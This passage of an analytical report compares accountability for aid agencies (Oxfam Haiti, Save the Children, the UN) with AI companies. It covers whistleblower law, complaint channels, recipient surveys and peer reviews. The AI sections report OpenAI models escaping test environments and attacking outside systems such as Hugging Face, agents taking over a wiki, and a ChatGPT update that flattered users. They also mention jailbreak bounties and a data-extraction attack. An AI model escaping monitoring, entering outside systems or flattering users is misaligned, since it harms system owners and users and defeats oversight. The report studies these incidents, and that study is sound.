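In May a UN judge ordered the organisation to reinstate him. Common Dreams' *UN Must Reinstate Whistleblower Who Exposed Allegations of Child Sexual Abuse* (2015) describes this as a ruling that the UN had unlawfully retaliated, but the order lifted the suspension only while an internal review went on. Several governments pressed the secretary-general, who appointed an independent panel. The panel's December report, *Taking Action on Sexual Exploitation and Abuse by Peacekeepers* (Deschamps, Jallow and Sooka, 2015),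 called the failure to care for victims or punish offenders a second betrayal of trust.

*Top UN whistleblower resigns, citing impunity and lack of accountability* reports that the panel cleared Kompass and found a "gross institutional failure" in which officials passed the matter around for more than a year. The UN's internal investigators closed their case against him the following month. He resigned later in 2016 over what he called the UN's failure to hold senior officials accountable (Scott, in *UN Sex Abuse Whistleblower Resigns*).

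| | Told first | First response | What forced action | Time to an official finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans | Oxfam's managers | Referral to a director, gradual hiring | Press coverage | 4½ years from December 2014 |
| Save the Children UK | HR | An apology within days | A repeated complaint, then press coverage | 8 years |
| Kompass | French authorities | Suspension by the UN | Press coverage and pressure from governments | About 1½ years |

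Of the staff who reported, Kompass got an official finding fastest and was treated most harshly. The others reported internally first, as employers ask staff to do, and waited much longer for a finding. Evans's case also shows that reporting to an outside body is not enough, because the regulator she approached in 2015 had the power to act and did nothing with what she told it.

### How many aid workers are afraid to report

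Good figures on staff reporting are scarce. Lewis Silkin surveyed Save the Children UK's staff in 2015 and got 405 responses, about 37 per cent of the workforce. Some staff said colleagues did not always feel able to raise concerns because they feared being reprimanded, otherwise disadvantaged or pressured to drop the matter. The Commission's account does not give the percentage who said this. A second review in 2018 found that some staff who experienced harassment or bullying were still not reporting it.

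In November 2018 the consultancy Deloitte ran a larger survey of UN staff and contractors, asking whether anyone had sexually harassed them in the past two years and what they had done about it. About 30,000 people answered, or 17 per cent of those invited. A third said they had experienced harassment, and only about one in three of those had taken any action.

This is evidence that staff did not report, but fear is only one possible reason. Some may have thought the incident too minor or expected a report to change nothing. The low response rate could also have biased the figures in either direction. Both surveys concern harassment of staff, and a worker who sees a colleague exploiting a refugee faces a different decision, because the worker could choose not to get involved. Brown (2016), a former UN human rights official, told the US Senate in testimony about the Kompass case that abuse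 in peacekeeping missions was vastly under-reported and that victims feared retaliation. Her testimony describes barriers to reporting but does not measure them.

A better survey would describe one concrete case to aid workers, such as a manager trading food for sex, and ask whom they would tell and what they would expect to happen to them if they did.

### Where legal protection runs out

British law protects workers who disclose wrongdoing in the public interest, including to the Charity Commission. An employee based abroad, however, has to show a strong connection with Britain to be protected. A manager posted from London can often do this, but a driver hired in Port-au-Prince usually cannot. Local staff are the most likely to hear what people in a camp are saying, yet they usually have to rely on local law, in a country where the courts may barely function after a disaster.

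Short contracts weaken protection even where the law applies. An employer has to give a reason for sacking a whistleblower, but can let a six-month contract expire and say that the grant ran out, which in aid work is often true. Evans told MPs that managers who decide on contract extensions have power over junior staff, and that abusers pick out those staff. She said that people who reported did not have adequate protection, and described a woman who complained and then received her notice from the man who had assaulted her.

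Asmita Naik, who worked on the 2002 report about West Africa, added at the same hearing that permanent staff also hold back because they may fear losing a promotion or being posted somewhere they do not want to go. She said that after her own team reported, the UN refugee agency held no meeting on the allegations for two weeks, and that its head campaigned to discredit the findings once the story became public. Naik wanted a donor-backed ombudsman that victims and their advocates could appeal to when an agency failed to act.

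UN employees normally cannot sue the organisation in a national court, because treaties give it immunity. They can go to the UN's own tribunal, as Kompass did. Consultants and individual contractors cannot use the tribunal, although the UN's policy against retaliation nominally covers them. The secretary-general can waive an official's immunity from prosecution, but Naik told MPs she knew of no sexual abuse case in which this had happened.

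### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signatories to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

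Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. OpenAI had announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors two months before the story appeared, so a company can run a reporting channel while its contracts discourage people from speaking.

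In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using agreements that bar staff from criticising them over risks, to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish those who went public after other routes had failed.

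OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that autumn. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading AI companies to have published its policy in full. Most of the legal duties described below came later, and they give the other companies a reason to put their rules in writing. In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic promised to give staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework and not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public.

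### What the law now gives AI employees

California's SB 53 turns part of the open letter into law, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers such a risk is protected only by the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 does not protect contractors, although an earlier draft did.

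A covered employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

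The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the whistleblower a monthly update on the investigation and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except those a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

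These clauses address several of the failures at Save the Children UK. With quarterly reports, the trustees would have learned of the first complaint in spring 2012, but most of them did not hear of it for another three and a half years. Monthly updates would also have made it harder to leave a complaint uninvestigated.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as current employees. Employers with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also go straight to a public authority, and the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The main limit is geographic, because most of the people who train frontier models work in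 the United States, and someone who reports to Brussels from San Francisco may have trouble enforcing European rights against an American employer.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would close some of these gaps. It would protect employees and contractors across the industry who report security vulnerabilities or serious dangers, even where no law has been broken, and it would void contract terms that waive those rights. The bill has probably not moved far, given the impasse in Congress over AI legislation.

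### The warnings inside OpenAI

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that, months before OpenAI's models attacked outside systems, two employees had emailed top executives because they worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries the story, executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

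Greg Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI that same day. Employees told the newspaper that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, according to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the story, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper had seen the emails, so the warning is well documented. It is less certain that better monitoring would have stopped the attacks, but OpenAI's own technical report supports the warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of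 their test environments.

A group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the takeover for weeks.

A Reuters investigation in November traced the complaints to before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Five people said staff had taken security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic (AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026)). One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work, including model weights, in separate, restricted stores.

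OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". One of Reuters' sources gave some support for this, saying the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. That was a much larger response than Oxfam gave Evans, but it followed the July attack on Hugging Face, not the emails.

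In an earlier, more disputed case, an OpenAI programme manager warned the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him. Newser reports that the company said the dismissal was unrelated to his security concerns and that it disagreed with many of his claims. Outsiders cannot settle such a dispute without the personnel file, so the burden of proof in SB 53 matters.

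SB 53 probably would not have helped the two employees who sent the emails. To be protected, they would have needed the kind of safety jobs the act describes, and poor monitoring of a test may not look like a danger to 50 lives until something goes wrong. They would have had a stronger claim if OpenAI's published framework promised the monitoring they found missing, because the act requires companies to follow their published frameworks.

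### The channels compared

| Channel | Anonymous reports | Recipient outside management | Contractors | Duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British charity | Up to the employer | Charity Commission | Many, if they count as workers | None in law |
| UN | Accepted by internal investigators | Outside bodies only under strict conditions | Covered by policy, but no access to the tribunal | After six months without a reply, an outside report may be protected |
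| SB 53 | Required at the largest developers | Attorney general or a federal authority | Not covered | Monthly updates |
| EU directive | National law decides; the AI Office accepts them | National authorities and the AI Office | Covered | Feedback within three months |
| White House accord | No known provision | No known provision | No known provision | No known provision |

On paper, a safety researcher at a large Californian lab now has a better channel for reporting concerns than most aid workers, but a contractor who tests models for the same lab does not. The outside contractors that AI companies use to test models and label data resemble aid workers on short contracts, because a company that dislikes a report can stop sending them work.

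The accord's auditors could fill part of the gap without a change in the law. Like Evans, they could give employees and contractors a confidential survey, then compare the answers with the number of reports in the company's channel. If the two differed widely, the board committee would know that people were keeping quiet.

### Whether well-paid employees speak more freely

AI staff seem likely to find it easier to speak up than local aid workers, so the aid record seems too pessimistic a guide to what they will do. An AI researcher can usually find another job within weeks and may have savings to live on, while a local aid worker may be supporting an extended family on the only steady salary in town.

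Kokotajlo's refusal supports this, since few aid workers could risk most of their family's wealth on a principle. But high pay also gives people more to lose. Suppose an aid worker earns $30,000 a year and a researcher holds $4 million in company shares that she cannot yet sell. If reporting carries a 10 per cent risk that the aid worker loses a year's pay or the researcher loses her shares, their expected losses are $3,000 and $400,000 respectively. The aid worker's loss could still hurt more, because it might mean being unable to pay rent or school fees. Wealth the researcher already controls would protect her, but employees of a private company often cannot sell their shares without its permission.

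OpenAI and Anthropic are both planning stock market listings, which should loosen this hold once staff can sell their shares freely. American securities law also protects employees of listed companies who report that the company has misled investors, and this could cover reports of false statements about safety.

Confidentiality restricts AI researchers more than aid workers. An aid worker can describe abuse without revealing anything the agency owns, but a researcher who explains why a model is dangerous may have to describe how it works. A 2016 US law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect disclosures to journalists, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Researchers on work visas have another reason for caution, because if they lose their jobs they generally have 60 days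 to find a new sponsor or leave the country.

The signatures on the 2024 letter are a small test of the claim. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. The employees who spoke to The New York Times in 2026 also withheld their names. Will DePue, a researcher, criticised the company's security openly after resigning in April. Evans had also left Oxfam before she spoke in public. Money seems to help AI staff leave and then talk, but there is little sign that it helps them speak openly while they still work there, when a warning could stop a bad test or delay a release.

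Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports received from covered employees. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, for the reason Evans gave about agencies with only a couple of reports. A few reports from employees at each large developer, followed by changes that an outsider could confirm, would be better evidence that employees trust the channel.

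## Surveys of aid recipients: why complaint channels go unused

A lack of complaints from a refugee camp may mean only that people there are afraid to speak, so researchers have asked people in camps and villages whether they would complain and what stops them.

### Two field studies from 2007

The Humanitarian Accountability Partnership commissioned one of the earliest studies, *To complain or not to complain* (Lattu 2008). Researchers held 65 consultations with 295 refugees in Kenya, Namibia and Thailand between August and November 2007. They asked individuals and small groups whether they would report an aid worker for sexual exploitation, whom they would tell, and what had happened to anyone who had complained. The vast majority said they would not complain. Only three people said an agency had ever asked them how to prevent abuse.

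The same year, Save the Children UK held 38 focus groups with 341 people in Southern Sudan, Côte d'Ivoire and Haiti. About three-quarters of the participants were aged 10 to 17. *No One to Turn To* (Csáky, 2008) reports that more than half recalled cases in their community in which aid workers or peacekeepers coerced children into sex, often in exchange for food or money. The overwhelming majority said they would not report a case and had never heard of anyone else doing so.

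Neither study can show how common abuse was. Save the Children chose places where it had already heard of abuse, and several members of one focus group may have recalled the same incident. In Namibia, aid agencies helped choose the participants. The finding that people were reluctant to complain is more reliable, because two separate teams heard much the same thing in six countries. Participants who wanted to please an interviewer linked to an aid agency would probably have exaggerated their willingness to complain, so they may have been more reluctant than they said.

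### Why people stay silent

Many people were afraid of losing aid. A teenage boy in Southern Sudan told Save the Children that his community needed the agency and worried that it would leave if anyone complained. Children who traded sex for food had even more to lose, since a report could cut off their supply. In Thailand, refugees also worried about seeming ungrateful.

Only about a third of Lattu's participants in Kenya and Namibia knew that there were rules aid workers must follow. Awareness campaigns had reached 68 per cent of the people Csáky asked, and nearly two-thirds of participants felt they knew what to do about abuse. But when the researchers pressed them for details, most children said they would tell a relative, and only a handful of participants named a formal channel. Nobody mentioned the staff whom some agencies had appointed to receive these reports. An agency that counts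 how many people attended its awareness sessions would therefore overestimate how many could complain.

People also distrusted channels that ran through the accused organisation or its local allies. Leaders in the Thai camps expected complaints to go through them, and some gained money or status by settling disputes. A young girl in Haiti said even the local leader would not approach the organisation for fear it would drive him out of the village. A teenage girl in Côte d'Ivoire wanted somewhere "confidential and independent" that would take a report forward.

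Unanswered complaints also discouraged people from making new ones. Refugees in Thailand saw the complaint boxes as black holes, although the aid consortium that ran them said it received about a dozen complaints a month. In Namibia, agencies seemed to investigate complaints routinely, but few refugees knew this. They saw staff lose their jobs and assumed nobody had looked into the facts. Csáky also examined 856 allegations of sexual misconduct made against four UN bodies from 2004 to 2006, and found that 62 per cent were still unresolved at the end of the year in which they were reported. This figure somewhat overstates the delay, because there was too little time to properly investigate complaints made late in the year.

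Some obstacles would remain even with a better channel. Some children expected their parents to beat them for speaking up. In parts of Southern Sudan, a family receives cattle when a daughter marries, and might receive fewer if people knew she had been abused. Many refugees wanted the offender imprisoned or the victim compensated, and an agency's disciplinary process can do neither.

A rough calculation shows which reforms would help most. In an invented example, a refugee's family receives food worth $40 a month. She thinks that if she complains, there is a 5 per cent chance of action and a 10 per cent chance that her family will lose a year's food, worth $480. Her expected loss is $48, so she will complain only if action would be worth more than $960 to her ($48 ÷ 0.05).

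| Change | Value of action needed before she complains |
|---|---|
| None | $960 |
| The agency opens a second hotline that works no better | $960 |
| The chance of action doubles to 10% | $480 |
| The chance of losing food falls to 1% | $96 |

Refugees in all three countries Lattu studied had heard of aid workers losing their jobs for misconduct, and one refugee in Thailand called a recent investigation a significant improvement on earlier years. But some in Namibia thought the dismissals might also make offenders more secretive or lead them to buy their victims' silence.

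### What newer surveys show

Agencies have opened many more channels since 2007, but most recipients still cannot use one. ALNAP, a network that studies the aid sector's performance, surveys recipients every few years. Its *Accountability & Participation* found that more people could give feedback in 2015–2017 than before, but their feedback seldom led to major changes. ALNAP's *Crisis-affected populations, accountability and dignity* (2022) reports that one recipient in three could give feedback or complain, about the same as in 2018.

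Ground Truth Solutions, a research organisation, specialises in asking people in crises what they think of the aid they get. In the Central African Republic, Ground Truth Solutions (2021) found that 26 per cent of respondents knew how to give feedback or complain, and that 36 per cent of those who had complained got a response. If 100 people had a grievance, everyone who knew how to complain did so, and the response rate stayed the same, about nine would hear back:

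**100 × 0.26 × 0.36 ≈ 9**

More recent work supports these findings but gives fewer numbers. *Rethinking humanitarian principles* (Buder and Sattler, 2024) drew on surveys and discussions in Chad and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Many people there wanted aid workers to be present more often so that they could ask questions or complain in person. A UNICEF official told the researchers that failing to answer complaints was a "red line".

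Ground Truth Solutions' *I ask you to involve us, because without us, it will not* (2025) reports that the share of people in its Chadian surveys who do not know how to complain has been consistently high since 2018. The researchers returned to Chad between July and September 2025 and held 22 community discussions and 24 interviews with adults who had recently received aid. Refugees said that intermediaries did not pass on their messages accurately. Some participants travelled for up to three days to attend the final session, so apathy is a poor explanation for why they do not use complaint channels.

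The notes to Trumanitarian's *Less of the same*, a podcast with a guest from Ground Truth Solutions, give a more positive account of Chad, describing it as an outlier where people feel able to give feedback. The two accounts may concern different places, and Ground Truth Solutions warns that its Chadian results are not comparable across years or provinces. People may also feel free to talk to a visiting aid worker without knowing how to make a complaint that somebody has to answer.

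Complaint channels can work well for everyday problems. The aid agency Acted (2026) publishes a register that records how each complaint arrived, what staff did about it, whether it was justified and when the complainant got an answer. In March 2026 a man in Syria complained by text message that the organisation's workers had left rubbish in front of his house, and staff visited him. He risked little by complaining, and anyone could see the rubbish. *The right to a say and the duty to respond*, an earlier study for the Humanitarian Accountability Partnership (HAP International), also found cases in which complaints had improved services, though the Partnership had an interest in that result because it required its members to run such channels.

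In ALNAP's 2022 survey, people who had given feedback were 2.9 times more likely to say that aid workers treated them with dignity. Being heard may improve how people feel about aid, but agencies that treat people well may also be easier to talk to.

### Joint channels

Someone in a camp may get water from one agency, food from another and medical care from a third, each with its own hotline. Csáky proposed a single local channel in every emergency, set up by the UN's team in the country and paid for with a fixed share of donors' money. It would take complaints about any organisation and press the employer and the local courts to act. HuffPost's *Still No One to Turn to*, an opinion piece written two years later, reports that a UN task force was still working on guidance for such channels.

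The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, where UN bodies and large charities coordinate their work, later piloted joint channels in Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and published a guide based on them in 2016. Usually, a shared hotline or help desk takes the complaint, the victim is referred for medical or other help, and the channel passes the allegation to the accused person's employer, which investigates and is supposed to report back. Complainants no longer have to work out which agency employs the person they are complaining about. But the employer still investigates its own staff, and the joint channel cannot punish it for investigating badly.

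ALNAP's *Putting people at the centre* concludes that work on collective channels has not led to meaningful engagement with communities, even though many countries now have joint working groups and frameworks. In its 2022 briefing, ALNAP found that the sector still lacked ways for communities to obtain sanctions or redress.

CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* found that standards and mechanisms had multiplied without consistently changing behaviour or bringing consequences for agencies that ignored them. It also found that organisations improve when they measure themselves against the Core Humanitarian Standard over time, with the largest gains in the hardest areas. The Alliance sponsors the standard and so has an interest in that second finding, but HQAI's audits also showed complaint handling improving from a very low start. The report says that community engagement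 and safeguarding have been among the first functions cut in the current funding crisis.

### Why nobody created a humanitarian ombudsman

An ombudsman would have given aid recipients someone outside the agencies to turn to. The British agencies that tested the idea in Sierra Leone, Afghanistan and Cambodia dropped it for practical reasons.

A national ombudsman relies on laws that make public bodies hand over files, and on a parliament that reads its reports. No government could have given a humanitarian ombudsman such powers over agencies registered in dozens of countries, some of them working where the state had collapsed. The ombudsman would have needed the agencies' consent, which the worst agencies could have refused. It would also have needed staff who spoke the local languages and could travel safely in every crisis.

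These objections are serious, but the agencies also had an interest in the outcome. A membership body let each agency run its own complaint channel, and the 2007 studies showed that many recipients had little trust in such channels. A single-country ombudsman with authority over every agency funded by a group of donors would have avoided several of the practical problems.

British MPs revived the idea in 2018, recommending an independent ombudsman after the Haiti scandal. Dorothea Hilhorst, Asmita Naik and Andrew Cunningham examined the proposal for the Dutch government and found considerable support for it. Donors at the London summit instead chose measures that could build on existing organisations. An ombudsman would have needed several governments to agree on its powers and fund it for years, which they have not done.

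### Who could complain about AI

An AI user can complain far more easily than a refugee, often by pressing a button beside the chatbot's answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. Users complained publicly, and the company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

The same case shows a weakness of ordinary feedback, since people can like an answer that harms them. OpenAI said it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably made the flattery worse because people tend to reward answers that agree with them.

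Some of the people most at risk may be unable to complain. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning each week. OpenAI had to analyse conversations to produce this estimate, because it could not have done so by counting complaints. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused these users' distress.

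Other people are harmed by products they never used. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was able to object in 2023 because members of the public told him that ChatGPT had described him as a guilty party in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. The organisations whose systems AI models entered during tests in 2026 were in a similar position, and not all of them would have had engineers like Hugging Face's who could trace an intrusion.

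Outside researchers are a third source of complaints, and often the most useful. In 2023 a team that included Google DeepMind researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reproduce training data, including people's contact details. The team told OpenAI in August and published 90 days later, which gave the company time to respond.

Researchers can also lose access to the AI models they test. Testing a model's safeguards may require breaking the company's terms of use, and the company can close the account of anyone who does. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testing from lawsuits and account bans. Losing an account is much less serious than losing food, but it gives researchers a similar reason not to report problems.

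### The channels that exist for AI

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | What the complainant is owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company report forms | Mainly users | Whatever the company chooses | Whatever the company promises |
| Flaw-disclosure policies | Mainly researchers | Often security bugs, sometimes failures of a model's safeguards | Whatever the policy promises |
| SB 53 | Developers must report, the public may | Critical safety incidents | No right to an answer |
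| EU AI Act | Anyone who suspects a breach of the act | Breaches of the act | The national authority must take the complaint into account |
| US Take It Down Act | People shown in intimate images without consent | Real and AI-generated images on online platforms | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request |

Companies' flaw-disclosure policies vary in what they accept. When OpenAI began paying outsiders for security bugs in 2023, it excluded tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules and directed people to a separate form. Anthropic has paid for some such tricks. In February 2025 it invited the public to break new safeguards. 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, and the company paid $55,000 to four winners. The test shows that many outsiders will look for flaws when a company invites them, explains the rules and promises money, but it lasted about a week and covered one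 system.

A flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models too. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues for a standard report form, legal protection for researchers, and a shared centre to pass reports to every affected company. The centre would save researchers from searching for a dozen different forms. But unless someone could require companies to fix the reported flaws, it would have the same weakness as the joint complaint channels in aid.

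Figures on ordinary complaints are scarce. Wired reported in October 2025 that the Federal Trade Commission had received 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT in nearly three years. Most concerned everyday matters such as subscriptions, but several people described delusions that they blamed on the chatbot. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so one can infer almost nothing from 200 complaints about how often it does harm. Most users probably never thought of writing to a federal agency. Companies could fill the gap by publishing how many safety complaints they receive, how many they answer and how long they take to respond, as Acted does case by case for some of its work.

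California's SB 53 lets anyone report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, but it defines these incidents narrowly. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that broke into a company's computers and injured nobody might not qualify, and Mayor Hood's complaint certainly would not. There is no official count yet because the office doesn't have to start publishing anonymised yearly summaries until 2027.

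The EU AI Act is broader, allowing anyone with grounds to think an organisation has broken it to complain to a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also deals with unsafe products. People can also demand an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects them, such as a job rejection. But complainants have no guarantee of compensation or even an investigation under the act. The European Commission's AI Office is the main supervisor for the large models behind chatbots, and only businesses that build products on those models have a specific right under the act to complain to the office. An ordinary person can still write to it, but without the same formal standing.

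The strongest right in the table covers only intimate images shared without consent. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that don't. Victims don't have to persuade the company that the matter is important. But removal requests cannot keep up with mass production. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's chatbot Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026. Changing what the model will produce protects many more people than removing images one at a time.

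The White House accord has no known complaint channel for the public. Its auditors could still ask to see how each company handles complaints. That would be a sensible place to start because aid organizations score lowest on complaint handling in their audits.

### Where complaints come too late, or never

An aid agency that learns of one abuser can remove him before he harms anyone else. But if an AI model helps someone release a dangerous virus, the first complaint may arrive after the outbreak is beyond control. Reports of near misses could still help, for instance if a researcher finds that a model gives dangerous instructions and the company fixes the model in time. But that depends on a researcher looking for the flaw before an attacker uses it.

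Other harms stay hidden from the people they affect. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington put different names on more than 550 real CVs and compared how three language models ranked them for jobs. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of the tests. A rejected applicant would have seen only a rejection email. Even a right to an explanation helps little if applicants do not know that software ranked their CVs, and a single explanation cannot reveal a pattern across thousands of applications.

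AI companies can use one credible report to find similar cases in their stored conversations, whereas aid agencies have no comparable record to search. In another invented example, a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day and gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000, or 1,000 a day. If 1 per cent of the people affected report it, the company gets ten reports, perhaps among 50,000 complaints about other things. Once a reviewer recognises one of the ten, the company can search for the 990 cases that went unreported. This requires the company to keep the conversations, which reduces users' privacy.

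| Harm | Who is likely to notice | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about a named person | The person, if someone tells them | A complaint form open to non-users, with a deadline for an answer |
| Sexual images of real people | Often the victim | Fast removal, and testing what the model will produce |
| A model entering outside systems | The system's owner, who may not know the source | The company's own logs, and a contact point for outsiders |
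| A way around a model's safeguards | Researchers and attackers | Protected flaw reports, and testing before release |
| Encouragement of delusions | Relatives more often than the user | Reports from relatives, and analysis of conversations |
| Bias in hiring or lending | Rarely any one applicant | Statistical tests across many cases |
| Help with biological weapons | Probably nobody in time | Testing before release, and outside audits |
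| Theft of model weights | Possibly the company's security staff | Security audits, and reports by staff |

If AI companies repeat the aid sector's record, they will create many complaint forms, and the people with the most serious complaints will seldom use them. An auditor could test this cheaply by sending each company 100 realistic reports through its public channels, some trivial and some serious, without saying who sent them. Half should come from people with no account. The auditor would count how many got a useful answer and check whether the serious ones reached someone able to act. A company that answered only 36 would do no better than the aid agencies in the Central African Republic. The auditor should also interview people the company is known to have harmed, because those who never found the form will not appear in its records.

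## Peer accountability: reviews among agencies and shared misconduct records

Aid agencies are well placed to judge one another because their teams work in the same camps and their staff often move between agencies. Some of the largest agencies began reviewing each other's work in 2003. Since 2019, a growing number have also used the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme to answer one another's questions about former staff.

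### Nine organisations review one another

The Steering Committee for Humanitarian Response (SCHR), an alliance of large aid organisations, held its first peer reviews between 2003 and 2006, after the West African scandal of 2002. They dealt with preventing sexual exploitation. A second round in 2008 and 2009 covered accountability to people affected by disasters, and SCHR (2010) describes how that round worked.

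Eight SCHR members and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, took part. They formed groups of three, and each organisation's work was open to review by the other two.

| Period | Organisations reviewing one another |
|---|---|
| March to July 2008 | CARE, Save the Children, International Committee of the Red Cross |
| September 2008 to February 2009 | Lutheran World Federation, Oxfam, UNHCR |
| February to June 2009 | Caritas, ACT, International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies |

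Each group began with self-assessments at headquarters and in two countries. A team from the three organisations, with an independent facilitator, then spent about 15 days in each country, mostly at project sites, and interviewed staff, partners and aid recipients. It also spent three days at each headquarters. The nine chief executives then met to discuss the reports and agree priorities for each organisation. A year later, each organisation had to report its progress to the others.

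The reports on individual organisations circulated among the participants, but SCHR published only a paper of common lessons. Outsiders could learn from it that most of the nine organisations lacked good complaint mechanisms, but not which had the worst.

The review reinforced work already under way at about half of the organisations and made accountability a higher priority at about a third. The rest were busy with restructuring and found it more of a burden than a help. Most thought the learning made the review worthwhile, though some complained that procedure had left too little time for discussion. These are participants' impressions, and SCHR concedes that the benefits are almost impossible to measure.

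### Why the reviews produced lessons and few sanctions

SCHR wanted a "safe space" for difficult questions, so it designed the reviews for learning. It let each organisation use its own definition of accountability, which left the reviewers with no common standard that an organisation could fail to meet. SCHR warned that peer reviews, unlike audits, do not provide clear, evidence-based findings.

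The groups of three also gave reviewers a reason to be gentle. CARE and Save the Children reviewed each other in the same months, so a harsh reviewer could expect a harsh review in return. SCHR could have avoided this by having the first group review the second, the second review the third, and the third review the first, so that no organisation reviewed its own reviewers.

A bad grade from INPO, the American nuclear industry's inspection body, can cost an operator money, whereas SCHR's members risked little more than embarrassment from a bad review. In terms of the compliance condition, SCHR's reviews made peers more likely to notice an agency's weakness but added very little to what the agency lost when they did.

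Confidentiality probably made the participants franker, as it did INPO's inspectors. In its lessons paper, SCHR warned bluntly that an organisation undermines its accountability to communities if it tolerates managers who abuse their power or gives staff no trusted way to raise grievances. SCHR published the paper in January 2010, the month of the Haiti earthquake. Oxfam had been through the review less than a year and a half earlier, and its staff in Haiti reported their director in July 2011.

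SCHR has continued to favour learning. Its *Prevention of Sexual Exploitation, Abuse and Harassment* includes a plan for members to share how they manage cases and to build a library of case studies.

### How Oxfam's former Haiti director found another job

Oxfam's former Haiti director led Action Against Hunger's work in Bangladesh from August 2012 to August 2014, starting a year after he left Oxfam. Action Against Hunger (2018) says it checked his references and contacted former employers, as far as French labour rules allowed, and that nobody warned it about him. It had no record of any alert about sexual misconduct during his two years there.

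The charity that hired Oxfam's former Haiti director in Bangladesh had received positive references from former Oxfam staff, according to *Oxfam sex scandal sacked official found new job in Bangladesh* (2018). Civil Society's *Ex-Oxfam Haiti director denies use of prostitutes* reports that Merlin, a medical charity, had pushed him out of an earlier job. In 2018 he denied using prostitutes, although Oxfam's investigators had recorded an admission in 2011.

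Other men from the Haiti case found work in the sector. The Independent reported that Mercy Corps hired one whom Oxfam had dismissed, and that Mercy Corps said Oxfam had given him a positive reference in 2015. Civil Society's *Oxfam admits 'serious error' after re-hiring man sacked over Haiti misconduct* (2018) reports that Oxfam rehired another within three months of sacking him, as a short-term consultant in Ethiopia from October to December 2011.

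Oxfam's 2011 internal report called for better ways to inform other agencies about staff behaviour, "to avoid recycling problem staff". When MPs asked Mark Goldring, then Oxfam's chief executive, why this had not happened, he said that several agencies had tried to design a system of shared notices but could not find a workable and legal way to run it (International Development Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018). They were worried about data protection, especially because an employer's finding of guilt is not a criminal conviction.

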